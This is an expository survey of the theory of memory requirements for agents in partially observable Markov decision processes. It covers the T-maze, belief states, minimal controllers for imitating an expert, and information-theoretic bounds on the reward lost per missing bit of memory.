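# How much internal memory competent behavior in partially observed environments requires

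## Partial observation, policies and ways of counting memory

An agent acts under partial observation when its current observation doesn't fully determine its situation. For example, a physician may know a patient's complaints but not yet the disease, and a robot's camera may show the same stretch of wall in two different rooms. Earlier observations often resolve the ambiguity, so the agent can do better by remembering some information from them. Researchers in automata theory, control engineering, information theory and machine learning have all studied how much it has to remember. They have not always defined "memory" the same way, so their answers can be compared only when their definitions are comparable.

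### The corridor task

The standard small example is a corridor with a sign at the entrance that reads "left" or "right", each with probability one half. The agent then takes n steps past identical walls, where it can only move forward, and reaches a junction that looks the same whichever sign was shown. Turning in the direction on the sign earns a reward of 1, and turning the other way earns 0. The task is usually called the T-maze, and *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) traces it to work by Bakker in 2001.

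A memoryless policy, which acts on the current observation alone, can only guess at the junction. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, give its best expected return as 0.5, against 1.0 for the optimal policy. One bit of memory is enough to achieve the optimal return in a corridor of any length, because the agent can store the sign at the entrance, keep the bit unchanged, and read it at the junction. A window policy (also called a finite-recall policy) sees only the last N observations and actions, so the window it needs depends on the corridor's length. At the junction the sign lies n + 1 steps back, and a policy whose window is one step too short earns no more than a memoryless policy.

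The forward-only rule matters because an agent free to move sideways could record the sign in its position by keeping to the left or the right wall. The section "Memory held outside the agent" discusses this strategy. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) prevents it by keeping the player from acting on the cue for a set number of steps.

### The general model

The corridor is an instance of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, together with

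- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), for moving from state s to s′ under action a;
- observation probabilities O(y | s), for observing y in state s;
- a reward r(s, a) and a probability distribution over starting states.

In the corridor, a state consists of the sign and the agent's position, so there are 2(n + 2) states before the turn. There are only four observations: "left", "right", "corridor" and "junction". *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) describes the task in much the same way.

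The history at time t is the sequence of observations and actions up to t. A policy maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its value is usually the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at time t multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, interprets discounting as random termination, where the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and so lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

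Regret is the difference between the best achievable value and a policy's value. (In online learning theory, it instead means the loss summed over training.) In a corridor with n = 100 and γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 arrives at step 101 and is worth 0.99^101, or about 0.36. The memoryless policy has a value of 0.18, so its regret is 0.18 in absolute terms and one half as a fraction of the best value. As the corridor gets longer, the absolute regret approaches zero while the fraction stays at one half, even though the bit of memory remains just as necessary. A regret bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it is normalized.

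Histories grow without limit, and the classical way to compress them is the belief: the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. After action a and observation y, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into

b′(s) = O(y | s) · Σ P(s | s′, a) b(s′) / P(y | b, a),

where the sum runs over the previous states s′ and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose, for a numerical case, that the rewarded side can switch between steps with probability 0.1 and that a sensor reports the side correctly with probability 0.8. An agent that puts probability 0.8 on "left" first allows for a switch, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the sensor then reads "left", the two weights are 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052, and the new belief in "left" is 0.592/0.644, or about 0.92.

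### Why the belief is enough, and why less may do

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, isolate two properties that make a summary of the history good enough for optimal control. The summary and the action together must fix the expected reward, and they must also fix the probabilities of the next summary. They call any summary with both properties an information state. The belief qualifies. The expected reward is the average of r(s, a) under b, the belief fixes the probability of each next observation, and the observation then fixes the next belief through the update above. Two histories with the same belief therefore face the same decision problem from that point on, and nothing in the older record can make one action better after the first history than after the second. Formally, the optimal value satisfies a Bellman equation on beliefs,

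V(b) = max over a of { Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(y | b, a) V(b′) },

with the first sum over states and the second over observations, and an agent that picks the maximizing action at each belief is optimal among all policies that use the full history.

Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits the result to Åström's 1965 work and notes that a belief over the current state is not enough when observations or actions are delayed. One can fix this by including the observations and actions still in transit in the state. The agent also needs the transition and observation probabilities to compute a belief.

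The theorem's converse does not hold. In the corridor, the belief tracks position as well as the sign and can take 204 different values over an episode with n = 100, but the one-bit agent earns the full reward with two memory states. Its memory is not even an information state, because halfway down the corridor the full history determines whether the next observation will be "corridor" or "junction", but the bit and the current observation do not. The agent does not need to predict this, because it will walk forward either way.

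Less extreme savings in memory are common. Fox explains that in linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, every belief that can arise is a Gaussian with a fixed covariance, so the agent needs to store only the mean. Proving that memory must distinguish two beliefs requires showing that merging them worsens performance, and the sufficiency theorem does not show this.

### What a memory figure counts

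Most of the theory measures memory with a finite-state controller, a policy whose memory takes one of finitely many values. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, specify a controller by three rules, which set the initial memory state from the first observation, pick an action from the current memory state and observation, and pick the next memory state from the current memory state, observation and action. A controller with B bits has at most 2^B memory states. They write D(B) for the smallest regret any B-bit controller can reach. In the corridor, D(0) is γ^(n+1)/2 and D(1) is zero. The section "How much reward is lost for each missing bit" covers the general case.

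Other measures are in use, and they come apart even in a task this small. For a corridor with n = 100:

| Measure | What it counts | Least the corridor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory states | Distinct values the memory can take | 2 |
| Capacity | Base-2 logarithm of the number of states | 1 bit |
| Entropy used | Average uncertainty about the memory state, given the current observation | 1 bit for an even sign |
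| Window length | Past steps in view | 101 |
| Numerical precision | Binary digits per stored number | 1 |
| Parameter count | Fixed numbers or entries that define the policy | At most 8 table entries |
| Computation time | Work per step | One table lookup |

A task can require a long window but little information, or a short window but many bits. Storing a window of 101 past observations at two bits each takes 202 bits, even if only one bit is useful. Remembering a sign with 1,024 possible messages for one step requires a window of length one, but ten bits of memory. Ni and colleagues define a task's memory length in terms of windows and point out that this measure ignores the number of bits.

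A window can be worse than another use of the same amount of memory, as Kutay and colleagues prove with a signal-reading task. A hidden label, 0 or 1, stays fixed for a while and is then redrawn. At each step the agent observes the time since the last redraw and a noisy reading of the label, and it is rewarded for guessing the label correctly. A controller that stores only the count of 1s since the redraw is optimal, and the count fits in B bits. A window holding the last B readings is strictly worse. With B = 3, the sequences 0000001 and 1110001 agree in their last four readings, so the window policy must treat them alike, although the best guess is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Giving two different histories the same memory state is called aliasing.

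Capacity and entropy differ when some memory states are rarer than others. If the sign reads "left" nine times out of ten, the entropy of the stored bit is 0.47 bits, but the agent still needs two memory states. Ordinary data compression could store many such signs together at close to 0.47 bits each. Fox notes that a controller cannot do this, because it must take in one observation and output one action at every step. For similar reasons, *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rate that a behavior requires, the entropy of the code that a trained agent uses, the capacity of its codebook, and bytes of storage. In one of the paper's robot tasks, the codebook had 16 entries, or 4 bits of capacity, but the trained agents used at most 0.10 bits while grasping.

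When memory consists of real numbers, its capacity depends on their precision. A recurrent network carries a vector, its hidden state, from one step to the next. A vector of 128 numbers at 32 bits each has a nominal capacity of 4,096 bits, but with unlimited precision a single number could encode the entire history. The memory needed to store beliefs also depends on precision. By a formula Fox gives, covering the beliefs over ten states with cells of edge length 0.1 takes about 2 × 10^10 cells, so identifying one cell takes about 34 bits.

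The parameter count does not measure memory. Parameters stay fixed while the policy runs, so they cannot store the sign from the current episode, and a network with a billion weights and no memory still earns 0.5 in the corridor. Computation time is also separate from memory. An exact belief update may sum over every pair of states, but the intermediate results count as memory only if they are kept for the next step.

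### Conventions that change the answer

Researchers differ on whether the current observation counts as memory. Kutay and colleagues don't count it. In the policy graphs of Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (2013), the action depends only on the current node, so the node has to encode the observation before the policy can act on it, and they count a memoryless policy as having one node per observation. Under that convention the corridor takes four nodes, two for walking and two for turning, and the memory required rises from one bit to two.

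A clock that isn't counted as memory can matter far more. Suppose the junction looks like the rest of the corridor and a turn anywhere else ends the episode with no reward. An agent whose rules may depend on the time still needs only two memory states. Without a clock, a deterministic controller has to count its steps separately for each sign, which takes 202 states when n = 100. Kutay and colleagues allow rules that vary with time, so their bounds hold even for agents with a clock.

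Sinha and Mahajan give a case in which the clock replaces memory entirely. An agent moves along an endless row of cells that show only two observations. In each cell, the correct action gives a reward of 1 and advances the agent, while the other gives −1 and sends it back to the start. One of the two actions is correct only in cells spaced ever further apart. A fixed schedule of actions gets a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The best deterministic policy that uses only the current observation gets about 4.0.

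Random choices can also replace memory. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* includes a three-state problem in which the agent always receives the same observation. At γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory or a clock picks one of the two actions with probability about 0.39 and beats both deterministic policies of that kind. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a game in which the player must visit each of several targets infinitely often. A deterministic player needs memory to alternate between them, but a memoryless player can win with probability one by picking each route with positive probability.

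Even with random action choices, the memoryless agent cannot do better than one half in the corridor. Sinha and Mahajan also prove that random action choices do not improve performance when the memory-update rule is given and the agent has a clock that does not count as memory. When the memory is an information state, neither a clock nor randomness helps.

The last convention is whether the agent must reproduce a particular behavior or only earn enough reward. Suppose the sign comes in 512 colors and a particular expert, after collecting the reward, names the color for no further gain. An agent that copies this expert must remember both the color and the side, which takes ten bits if the two are independent and evenly distributed. It would need only one bit to earn the reward, and none if a regret of one half is acceptable. Results on reproducing a fixed behavior ("The least memory that reproduces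 a given behavior") therefore do not apply to all near-optimal policies, since another policy may do as well with less memory.

### Running a policy, finding it and learning it

All of these figures cover only the memory an agent needs to run a policy that has already been found. Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013), in *My Brain is Full*, studied the search for policies. They used local search, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms to look for controllers with a few memory states on ten small POMDPs. The searches were more likely to reach an optimal policy when the controllers had more memory states than that policy needed.

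Adding memory increases the computation needed to find a good policy. If all three corridor actions were available everywhere, there would be 81 deterministic memoryless policies and about 1.7 million with one bit of memory. Meuleau and colleagues report that finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard in general. Fox describes a further problem specific to memory, which is that the search can get stuck because storing information helps only if the agent also uses it to choose actions. If the corridor agent neither writes the sign into its bit nor reads the bit at the junction, it gains nothing by starting to do only one of these, so it stays at 0.5.

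When an agent has to learn from experience, without a model of the environment, a task that requires little memory can still require a lot of data. Ni and colleagues trained agents on the corridor for up to 10 million steps. Agents built on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, began to fail at a memory length of 250, even though the task requires remembering only one bit and their hidden state had 128 numbers. Agents built on transformers, which had access to the whole episode, succeeded at memory lengths up to 1,500.

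Ni and colleagues then moved the sign one step behind the starting point, so the agent had to go back to read it. This adds at most one memory state, for "sign not yet read". Both kinds of agent failed at length 250, because the benefit of the first step back appeared only at the end of the episode. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap on a benchmark where the required memory does not depend on the delay. In 32 training runs that required two or three bits across 100 steps, no agent met their test for retaining them.

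## The least memory that reproduces a given behavior

A lower bound on memory must hold for every controller of a given size, regardless of how it was trained or how much it computes at each step. When an agent must reproduce one fixed behavior exactly, counting histories gives such a bound.

### Repeating a random string

Suppose an agent observes n random bits, one per step, and then has to repeat them in order. It learns nothing more about the string while it answers, so its answer depends only on its memory state when the string ends. Each memory state leads to a single answer, which is correct for only one string. An agent that never errs therefore needs 2^n memory states. With B < n bits of memory, an agent can answer correctly for at most 2^B of the 2^n strings, so it succeeds with probability at most 2^(B−n).

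*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for any sequence model with a finite set of internal states S. If the string has L symbols from an alphabet of size D, the model copies it correctly with probability at most |S|/D^L. This bound holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per step. It also covers models that read their own output as they answer, because the memory state at the end of the string determines that output. Randomness does not help either, since a randomized agent is a mixture of deterministic agents and the bound holds for each of them.

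With n = 10 bits to recall and B = 7 bits of memory, the probability of recalling all ten is at most 1/8. An agent can achieve this by storing the first seven bits and guessing the other three. The same agent gets 8.5 bits right on average, so a memory limit that severely reduces exact recall can cause only a mild loss when partial answers count. In practice, the limit can also be high enough to matter only for long inputs. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

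The agent needs just as many states, 2^n, even if it only has to report one bit. Suppose a query after the string names a position, and the agent must give the bit there. Any two different strings differ at some position, and the query may name it. If both strings led to the same memory state, the agent would give the same answer for both and be wrong for one.

### Histories that a continuation forces apart

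The query argument works for any behavior. If two histories leave an agent in the same memory state, and the same observations and actions then follow, it goes through the same memory states and acts the same way in both cases. So if some continuation can follow both histories, and the behavior requires different actions at the end of it, the two histories must lead to different memory states. If every pair in a set of K histories conflicts in this way, the agent needs at least K memory states.

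In automata theory, this idea leads to the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the late 1950s, which concerns machines that read a string and accept or reject it. Two strings are equivalent if no continuation leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. The theorem is that the smallest deterministic machine for a given set of strings has exactly as many states as there are equivalence classes, and is unique except for the names of its states. A machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs two states. One that accepts binary strings whose third-last symbol is 1 needs eight, because it has to remember the last three symbols. Any two different sequences of three symbols differ in some position, and adding up to two more symbols makes that position the third-last, so the machine must accept one string and reject the other.

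The number of equivalence classes is an upper bound on the number of states needed, as well as a lower bound, because a machine can use the classes as its states. Equivalent strings remain equivalent after the same next symbol, so the current class and the next symbol determine the next class. This argument assumes that every continuation is possible after every string, but in a partially observed environment, an observation that is common after one history may be impossible after another.

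Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, extends the theorem to POMDPs by merging two histories if every controller with at most m memory states would face the same probabilities of future observations after both. For controllers with a clock, the merged model exactly preserves expected return when the reward depends only on observations and actions. The guarantee is weaker when the reward depends on the hidden state. In the Tiger problem, where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, Nixon's bound on the lost value is too loose to be informative. Nixon's classes also preserve distinctions that some controller of the given size could detect but that a particular behavior never uses, so counting the memory for one behavior requires a relation that depends on that behavior.

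### The requirement for copying an expert

Li and colleagues define such a relation for an agent that must match an expert's action probabilities exactly at every step of a fixed-length episode. The expert's rule may refer to the hidden state, but they assume that the history determines how the expert will act. If the expert acted on information that never reached the agent, no amount of memory would let the agent copy the expert.

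The first case covers only the current action. Two hidden states belong to the same class if they produce the same observation and the expert has the same action probabilities in both. These classes form the behavioral quotient. If 512 equally likely hidden states look alike and the expert treats them as four equal groups, identifying the state takes nine bits, but the agent needs only two to choose its current action. The classes depend on action probabilities, so randomness in the expert's choices doesn't create more of them. In one check, the expert took a certain action with probability 0.7 in two hidden states and 0.3 in a third. The first two states form one class, so the agent needs 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits to tell all three apart.

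An agent may also have to keep information that its current action does not use. To capture this, the paper defines when two histories of equal length are *compatible*. At the last step, they are compatible if they end in the same observation and the same behavioral class. At any earlier step, they are compatible if

- they end in the same observation and the same behavioral class, and
- for every next action and observation that can follow both, the two extended histories are compatible.

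A relation is transitive if, whenever it links x to y and y to z, it also links x to z. When compatibility is transitive at every step, it sorts histories into classes. The main theorem states that these classes are then the least memory that reproduces the expert. Write Γ for the class of the current history, O for the current observation and C for the memory state of any controller that copies the expert exactly. Then

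H(C | O) ≥ H(Γ | O),

where H(· | O) is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. A single controller achieves equality at every step. Its update rules may vary with time, so a clock does not count as memory here.

The lower bound follows from comparing two histories that end in the same observation and leave any exact controller in the same memory state. The controller acts identically after both, so the expert must too. The histories still share an observation and a memory state after any common continuation, so backward induction from the last step shows that they are compatible. For a given observation, all histories that lead to the same memory state are therefore mutually compatible, and if compatibility is transitive, they lie in one class. The memory state and the observation together determine Γ, which gives the inequality.

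For the upper bound, the controller uses the classes as its memory states. All histories in a class have the same action probabilities. By the second condition in the definition, extending them with the same action and observation gives histories that also share a class, so the update rule is well defined.

### Two cues, used one after the other

In one of the paper's main tasks, an early cue indicates which side a robot arm should grasp an object from and which of two slots it should place it in. The side and the slot are independent, and both options for each are equally likely. The arm waits before grasping and again before placing, and the expert waits in the same way whatever the cue was.

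| Phase | Bits the current action needs | Bits memory must hold |
|---|---|---|
| First wait | 0 | 2 |
| Grasp decision | 1 | 2 |
| Second wait | 0 | 1 |
| Placement decision | 1 | 1 |
| After placement | 0 | 0 |

During the first wait, the histories "left side, slot A" and "left side, slot B" conflict because the arm can wait, grasp from the left and wait again after either one, but the expert then acts differently at the placement decision. Histories with different grasp sides conflict earlier, at the grasp. All four cue combinations therefore conflict with one another, so the agent needs four memory states, although each decision has only two options. After the grasp, "left side, slot A" and "right side, slot A" become compatible because no later decision separates them, and one bit is enough.

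Now suppose a display shows the slot again just before placement. During the first wait, histories that differ only in the slot lead to different displays, so no continuation that includes the display can follow both. Until the display appears, the expert acts the same way after both. The histories are therefore compatible, and the agent can forget the slot immediately after first seeing it. The memory requirement falls to one bit before the grasp and zero afterwards.

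A physical process can replace the display. In another of the paper's tasks, an object belongs to one of four mass classes, and its mass determines both the grasp side and the slot. The arm sags under heavier objects, so a trial lift reveals the class. The agent must hold two bits from the end of the trial lift until it decides how to grasp. After that it needs to hold none, because the second lift reveals the mass again before placement.

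The minimum depends on this allowance for future observations. An agent that had to predict what the display will show would need to remember the slot. Causal states keep the slot for this reason, since they group histories that give the same predictions for all futures ("What trained networks are found to store"). Training a memory to predict future actions can also make it store more than the minimum. On a small version of the task with the second display, a memory trained to predict the expert's future actions without seeing the observations in between carried 2.06 bits before the first decision and 1.29 after it. When the predictor also received those observations, the memory carried 1.12 and 0.08 bits, close to the required one and zero.

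### When compatibility is not transitive

The theorem does not apply to every task. Suppose three equally likely histories, A, B and C, end in the same observation, and the expert takes the same action after each. A lamp then lights up green or blue after A, red after B, and green or yellow after C. When the lamp is green, the expert turns left after A and right after C.

No lamp color can follow both A and B, or both B and C, so each of these pairs is compatible. But A and C are incompatible, since green can follow both. The agent can put B in the same memory state as either A or C. Both choices give two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, for an entropy of 0.92 bits. The smallest controller is therefore not unique, unlike the minimal automaton in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Merging every chain of compatible histories would put all three in one state, and the agent could not choose correctly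 at a green lamp. Giving every history with different possible futures its own state would use 1.58 bits, more than necessary.

In the general case, the memory states must satisfy two conditions. Each state may hold only mutually compatible histories, and two histories in the same state must move to the same state after any common continuation. Under the second condition, called closure, merging two histories can force further merges later. Li and colleagues prove that a grouping of histories meets both conditions if and only if some exact controller produces it. The minimum memory is therefore the lowest entropy among these groupings.

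Li and colleagues relate the problem of finding the least memory to the minimization of incompletely specified machines, a circuit design problem that Paull and Unger studied in 1959. In these machines, some outputs or next states are left unspecified, for instance because certain inputs never arrive in certain states. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) defines two states as compatible if they give the same outputs on every input sequence defined for both, and notes that this relation need not be transitive. The smallest machine corresponds to the smallest collection of compatible sets that covers all states and is closed, meaning that for each input, the specified next states from any one set all lie together in some set of the collection. These sets may overlap, but Li and colleagues use groupings without overlap because they need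 to know how often the agent is in each memory state.

Efficient algorithms exist for minimizing machines with complete tables, but open entries make minimization much harder. Pfleeger's *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines* (1973) showed that, for incomplete tables, deciding whether k states are enough is NP-complete under two standard reduction techniques. *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022) handles a related problem by writing "n classes are enough" as a logical formula and passing it to a solver, starting from n = 1.

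The problem is also hard for someone who has only recordings of the expert, which determine the table's entries only along the recorded runs. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) prove in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that finding the smallest machine consistent with such runs is NP-hard, even for a single run over two symbols. With several runs, even approximating the smallest size is NP-hard.

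These results concern the number of states, but Li and colleagues minimize entropy, so the results do not settle the complexity of the entropy problem. Their exact search works only on small instances. In one of their test environments, a corridor, a hidden drift pushes the agent sideways by an amount that never affects the expert's turns. Compatibility is not transitive there, and with three possible drifts the search had not finished after 25 minutes.

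They found the minimum for this corridor in a different way. In the first hall, given the current observation, no set of mutually compatible histories has probability above 1/4. No memory state can exceed 1/4 either, so the entropy is at least two bits. They then constructed a grouping of histories that uses exactly two bits. The same method gives one bit for the second hall, and both figures hold for every odd number of drifts from 3 to 13.

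### What trained agents stored

The theorem describes an ideal controller, which training may not find. Li and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated robot arm while carrying only one codebook entry from step to step. The codebook usually had 16 entries. The training loss combined the imitation error with a penalty on the entropy of the chosen entry. A run passed their test if its memory retained more than 90 percent of the required information at every step they checked. They looked at entropy only after this test, because an agent that has forgotten the cue also has a low-entropy memory. They also checked whether agents kept information elsewhere, such as in the arm's pose (see "Memory held outside the agent").

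Two of the tasks tested whether the required memory grows with M, the number of hidden possibilities. In the first, the object has one of M masses. The mass affects how the arm moves but never what the expert chooses, so no memory is required during the grasp. In the second, a display briefly shows one of M numbers. The expert chooses the grasp based on which quarter of the range the number falls in, and the slot based on which half. The quarter determines the half, so the memory required before the grasp is two bits for every M tested.

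The control agents had an additional training objective, system identification, which required the same memory to identify the hidden mass or number. The table gives the average entropy of the learned memory in bits. The identification column uses the largest codebook tried for each case, with up to 1,024 entries.

| Task | M | Required | Imitation | With identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mass | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.25 |
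| Hidden mass | 32 | 0 | 0.06 | 5.22 |
| Hidden mass | 128 | 0 | 0.03 | 6.84 |
| Hidden mass | 512 | 0 | 0.03 | 8.71 |
| Displayed number | 32 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.82 |
| Displayed number | 128 | 2 | 2.02 | 5.56 |
| Displayed number | 512 | 2 | 2.03 | 7.49 |

All the imitation runs on the mass task passed the test, as did 23 of 24 on the number task. A run cannot pass with much less than the required memory, so the informative result is that these runs used little more. The imitating agents also controlled the arm far better than the agents that had to identify the mass as well. With 512 masses, they completed the task in 99 percent of episodes, compared with 19 percent for the other agents.

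Control was poor when control and identification had to share one penalized memory, but storing the mass did not in itself hurt control. When the researchers gave identification a separate memory, success rose to between 90 and 97 percent, and the second memory carried another 4.1 to 6.0 bits.

Long delays caused failures even when the memory requirement stayed the same. A T-maze whose entrance sign carries two bits requires two bits of memory at every corridor length. Of eight runs at each length, six passed at 5 steps, four at 10, one at 20, and none at 40 or 80. Each run that passed carried 2.00 bits. Across 320 runs on the two-cue task, the odds of passing fell by about 14 percent for each additional step of delay, although the runs also differed in other settings.

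On the two-cue task with a 20-step wait, at most one run in eight passed even after doubling the training time or starting from an agent trained on a shorter wait. All eight runs passed at the same delay when the agent also had to predict, during training only, the expert's action at a random future step. The targets for this prediction came from a separate network that could see the whole history up to that step. Across five settings, 36 of 40 runs passed with this added training signal.

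The extra signal also led agents to store information they did not need. When the researchers kept it on throughout training, memory during the second wait carried 2.14 bits, although one was enough. Some of the excess was about the object's starting position, which helps predict the arm's exact movements. Phasing the signal out before the end of training reduced the total to 1.17 bits.

Even with this help, none of eight runs solved a 100-step corridor with a one-bit sign, whereas seven of eight ordinary recurrent networks with a hidden state of 128 numbers did. Some of the difficulty may come from making the memory so small. On a task that requires three bits, and so at least eight memory states, 24 runs were tried at each codebook size. None passed with 8 entries, 5 passed with 12, 15 with 16, and 23 with 24. Spare memory states also helped Lusena and colleagues in their direct searches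 for small controllers.

### One expert or any good policy

Each of these minimums is the memory needed to copy one particular expert. Another policy may earn the same reward with less memory, as with the expert who names the sign's color. If the arm in the two-cue task can lift the object equally well from either side, a policy that always grasps from the left needs one bit before the grasp instead of two. The theorem also applies to this policy, which has its own compatibility relation. Finding the least memory for a given level of reward would require minimizing over policies too.

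If several actions are equally good after a history, we can replace the expert's single choice with a set of acceptable actions. *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* studies machines with this kind of freedom, where all the states merged into one class must have an acceptable output in common. Checking histories in pairs is then not enough to determine whether a whole group can share a memory state. Suppose three histories end in the same observation, and the acceptable actions are left or straight after the first, straight or right after the second, and left or right after the third. Any two of them share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable after all three, so a deterministic agent cannot give them all the same memory state.

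*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) uses a similar freedom to build a small controller from an existing strategy. The method starts from a table of observation sequences and the strategy's actions. It marks the entries where the controller may do anything, and separately marks those where the strategy specifies no action, so the learning algorithm does not have to add memory states to reproduce arbitrary choices.

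The size of a minimized controller can therefore reflect the policy that training happened to produce more than the task. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) describes finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks that had learned small artificial games. For a game called Tracker, four extracted machines had 23, 58, 85 and 91 states. After minimization, three had 10 states each and 100 percent accuracy. The machine that started with 58 states still had 50, with 98 percent accuracy.

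## How much reward is lost for each missing bit

An agent that has to copy an expert exactly either has enough memory or fails. An agent that only has to earn reward can also run with too little memory and accept a loss. Kutay and colleagues measure this loss with the memory-performance gap,

D(B) = V* − V*(B),

where V* is the best value with the full history and V*(B) is the best value with B bits. D(B) cannot rise as B grows, because a controller can leave extra states unused. It is zero when B bits are enough for optimal control. Any particular B-bit controller gives an upper bound on D(B). A lower bound is harder to prove because it has to hold for all B-bit controllers.

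### A single decision

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a paper on memory for language-model agents, analyzes a single decision. The agent compresses a history into one of K memory states, then answers a query using only that state and the query. A group of histories can share a state with a loss of at most ε if and only if a single action is within ε of the best action after every history in the group. Two histories with different best actions can therefore share a state with little loss if a third action is nearly as good after both.

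Suppose there are more than K histories, and no single action is within ε of the best for any two of them. Two of these histories must share a memory state, so the agent loses more than ε after at least one of them. The paper also proves that deciding whether K memory states can keep the loss within a given level is NP-complete.

A longer task adds two complications. The agent's earlier actions affect which histories it encounters, and the same memory has to serve many decisions.

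### From wrong actions to lost value

Let Q*(b, a) be the value of taking action a at belief b and acting optimally, with full memory, from then on. The difference V*(b) − Q*(b, a) is the cost of that one choice. Kutay and colleagues start from an identity that expresses a controller's total loss as the expected discounted sum of these costs:

V* − V(controller) = E[ Σ γ^t ( V*(b_t) − Q*(b_t, A_t) ) ].

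Here A_t is the controller's action and b_t is the belief given the full history. The controller does not need to compute b_t. No term in the sum is negative, so the expected loss at any one step is a lower bound on the total loss.

To bound the cost at one step, they define a *decision witness*. It consists of

- N separate regions of beliefs, labeled 1 to N, with all other beliefs unlabeled;
- a set of current observations;
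- a correct action for each label and observation, where different labels have different correct actions under the same observation;
- a margin η > 0, which is the least that any other action costs.

The critical event is that the belief falls in a labeled region and the current observation belongs to the set. The agent then loses at least η unless it takes the correct action. Since each label has its own correct action, an agent that always chooses correctly must be able to work out the label from its memory and the current observation. This gives

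loss ≥ γ^t × η × P(critical event) × P(wrong label | critical event).

In the corridor, the two labels at the junction correspond to the two signs. The margin is 1, every agent reaches the junction, and a memoryless agent gets the sign wrong at least half the time, so the bound is γ^(n+1)/2, which equals D(0).

### Fano's inequality

In general, Kutay and colleagues use Fano's inequality to bound the probability of a wrong label. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) describes the inequality as relating conditional entropy to the probability of error when choosing among several hypotheses.

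Suppose someone guesses the label from some evidence and is wrong with probability p. To communicate the true label to this person, it is enough to say whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other N − 1 labels is correct. The first part carries at most h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The second carries at most log₂(N − 1) bits and arises only with probability p. Therefore

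H(label | evidence) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(N − 1).

If much uncertainty about the label remains, p cannot be small.

Let H be the entropy of the label given the current observation, within the critical event. A memory of B bits can reduce this entropy by at most B. The theorem also replaces h(p) with its maximum of 1 and N − 1 with N, which leads to

p ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N.

With 1,024 equally likely labels and 7 bits of memory, the agent errs with probability at least 0.2. If the current observation reveals the label, the agent needs no memory, and both H and the bound are zero.

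Bounds for different steps can be added, so if the witnesses imply an expected loss of at least c at every step, the total discounted loss is at least c/(1 − γ).

### Tracking a position on a cycle

Kutay and colleagues calculate D(B) exactly for a tracking task. A target starts at a random position on a cycle of K positions and moves by a random amount between −m and m at each step. The agent observes the starting position. At each later step, with probability q, it observes a beacon, which gives the target's current position. Otherwise it observes an odometry reading, which gives only the latest movement. At each step the agent names a position and earns a reward of 1 if the target is there.

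An agent with full memory always knows the position, because it can add each movement to the previous position. Its value is 1/(1 − γ). For an agent with limited memory, the difficult steps are those with an odometry reading. Given the reading alone, all K positions are equally likely. Each position is a label, with a margin of 1 because the agent's guesses do not affect the target. For any given reading, 2^B memory states lead to at most 2^B different guesses, so the agent is correct with probability at most 2^B/K. Summing over steps gives

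D(B) ≥ γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2^B/K).

A simple controller achieves this bound when 2^B divides K. It numbers the positions from 0 to K − 1 and stores the remainder when the position is divided by 2^B. With K = 8 and one bit, it stores whether the position is even or odd. A movement of 3 always turns an even position into an odd one, so the controller can update the remainder without knowing the position. For each remainder, it always guesses the same position with that remainder, which is correct with probability 2^B/K. It resets its memory at each beacon.

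Storing which half of the cycle the target is in would also take one bit, but would work less well. Moving one position takes the target into the other half from some positions but not from others, so the agent could not always update its memory correctly.

For γ = 0.9, q = 0.2 and K = 8, the full value is 10. The table compares the exact loss with two bounds, one from the full form of Fano's inequality and one from the simplified form in the theorem.

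| Bits | Exact loss D(B) | Full Fano bound | Simplified Fano bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first bit adds 0.9 to the reward, the second 1.8 and the third 3.6. Each bit doubles the number of positions the agent can tell apart, and a near miss gets no reward. An agent that needs three bits but has only two therefore loses more than a third of the full value.

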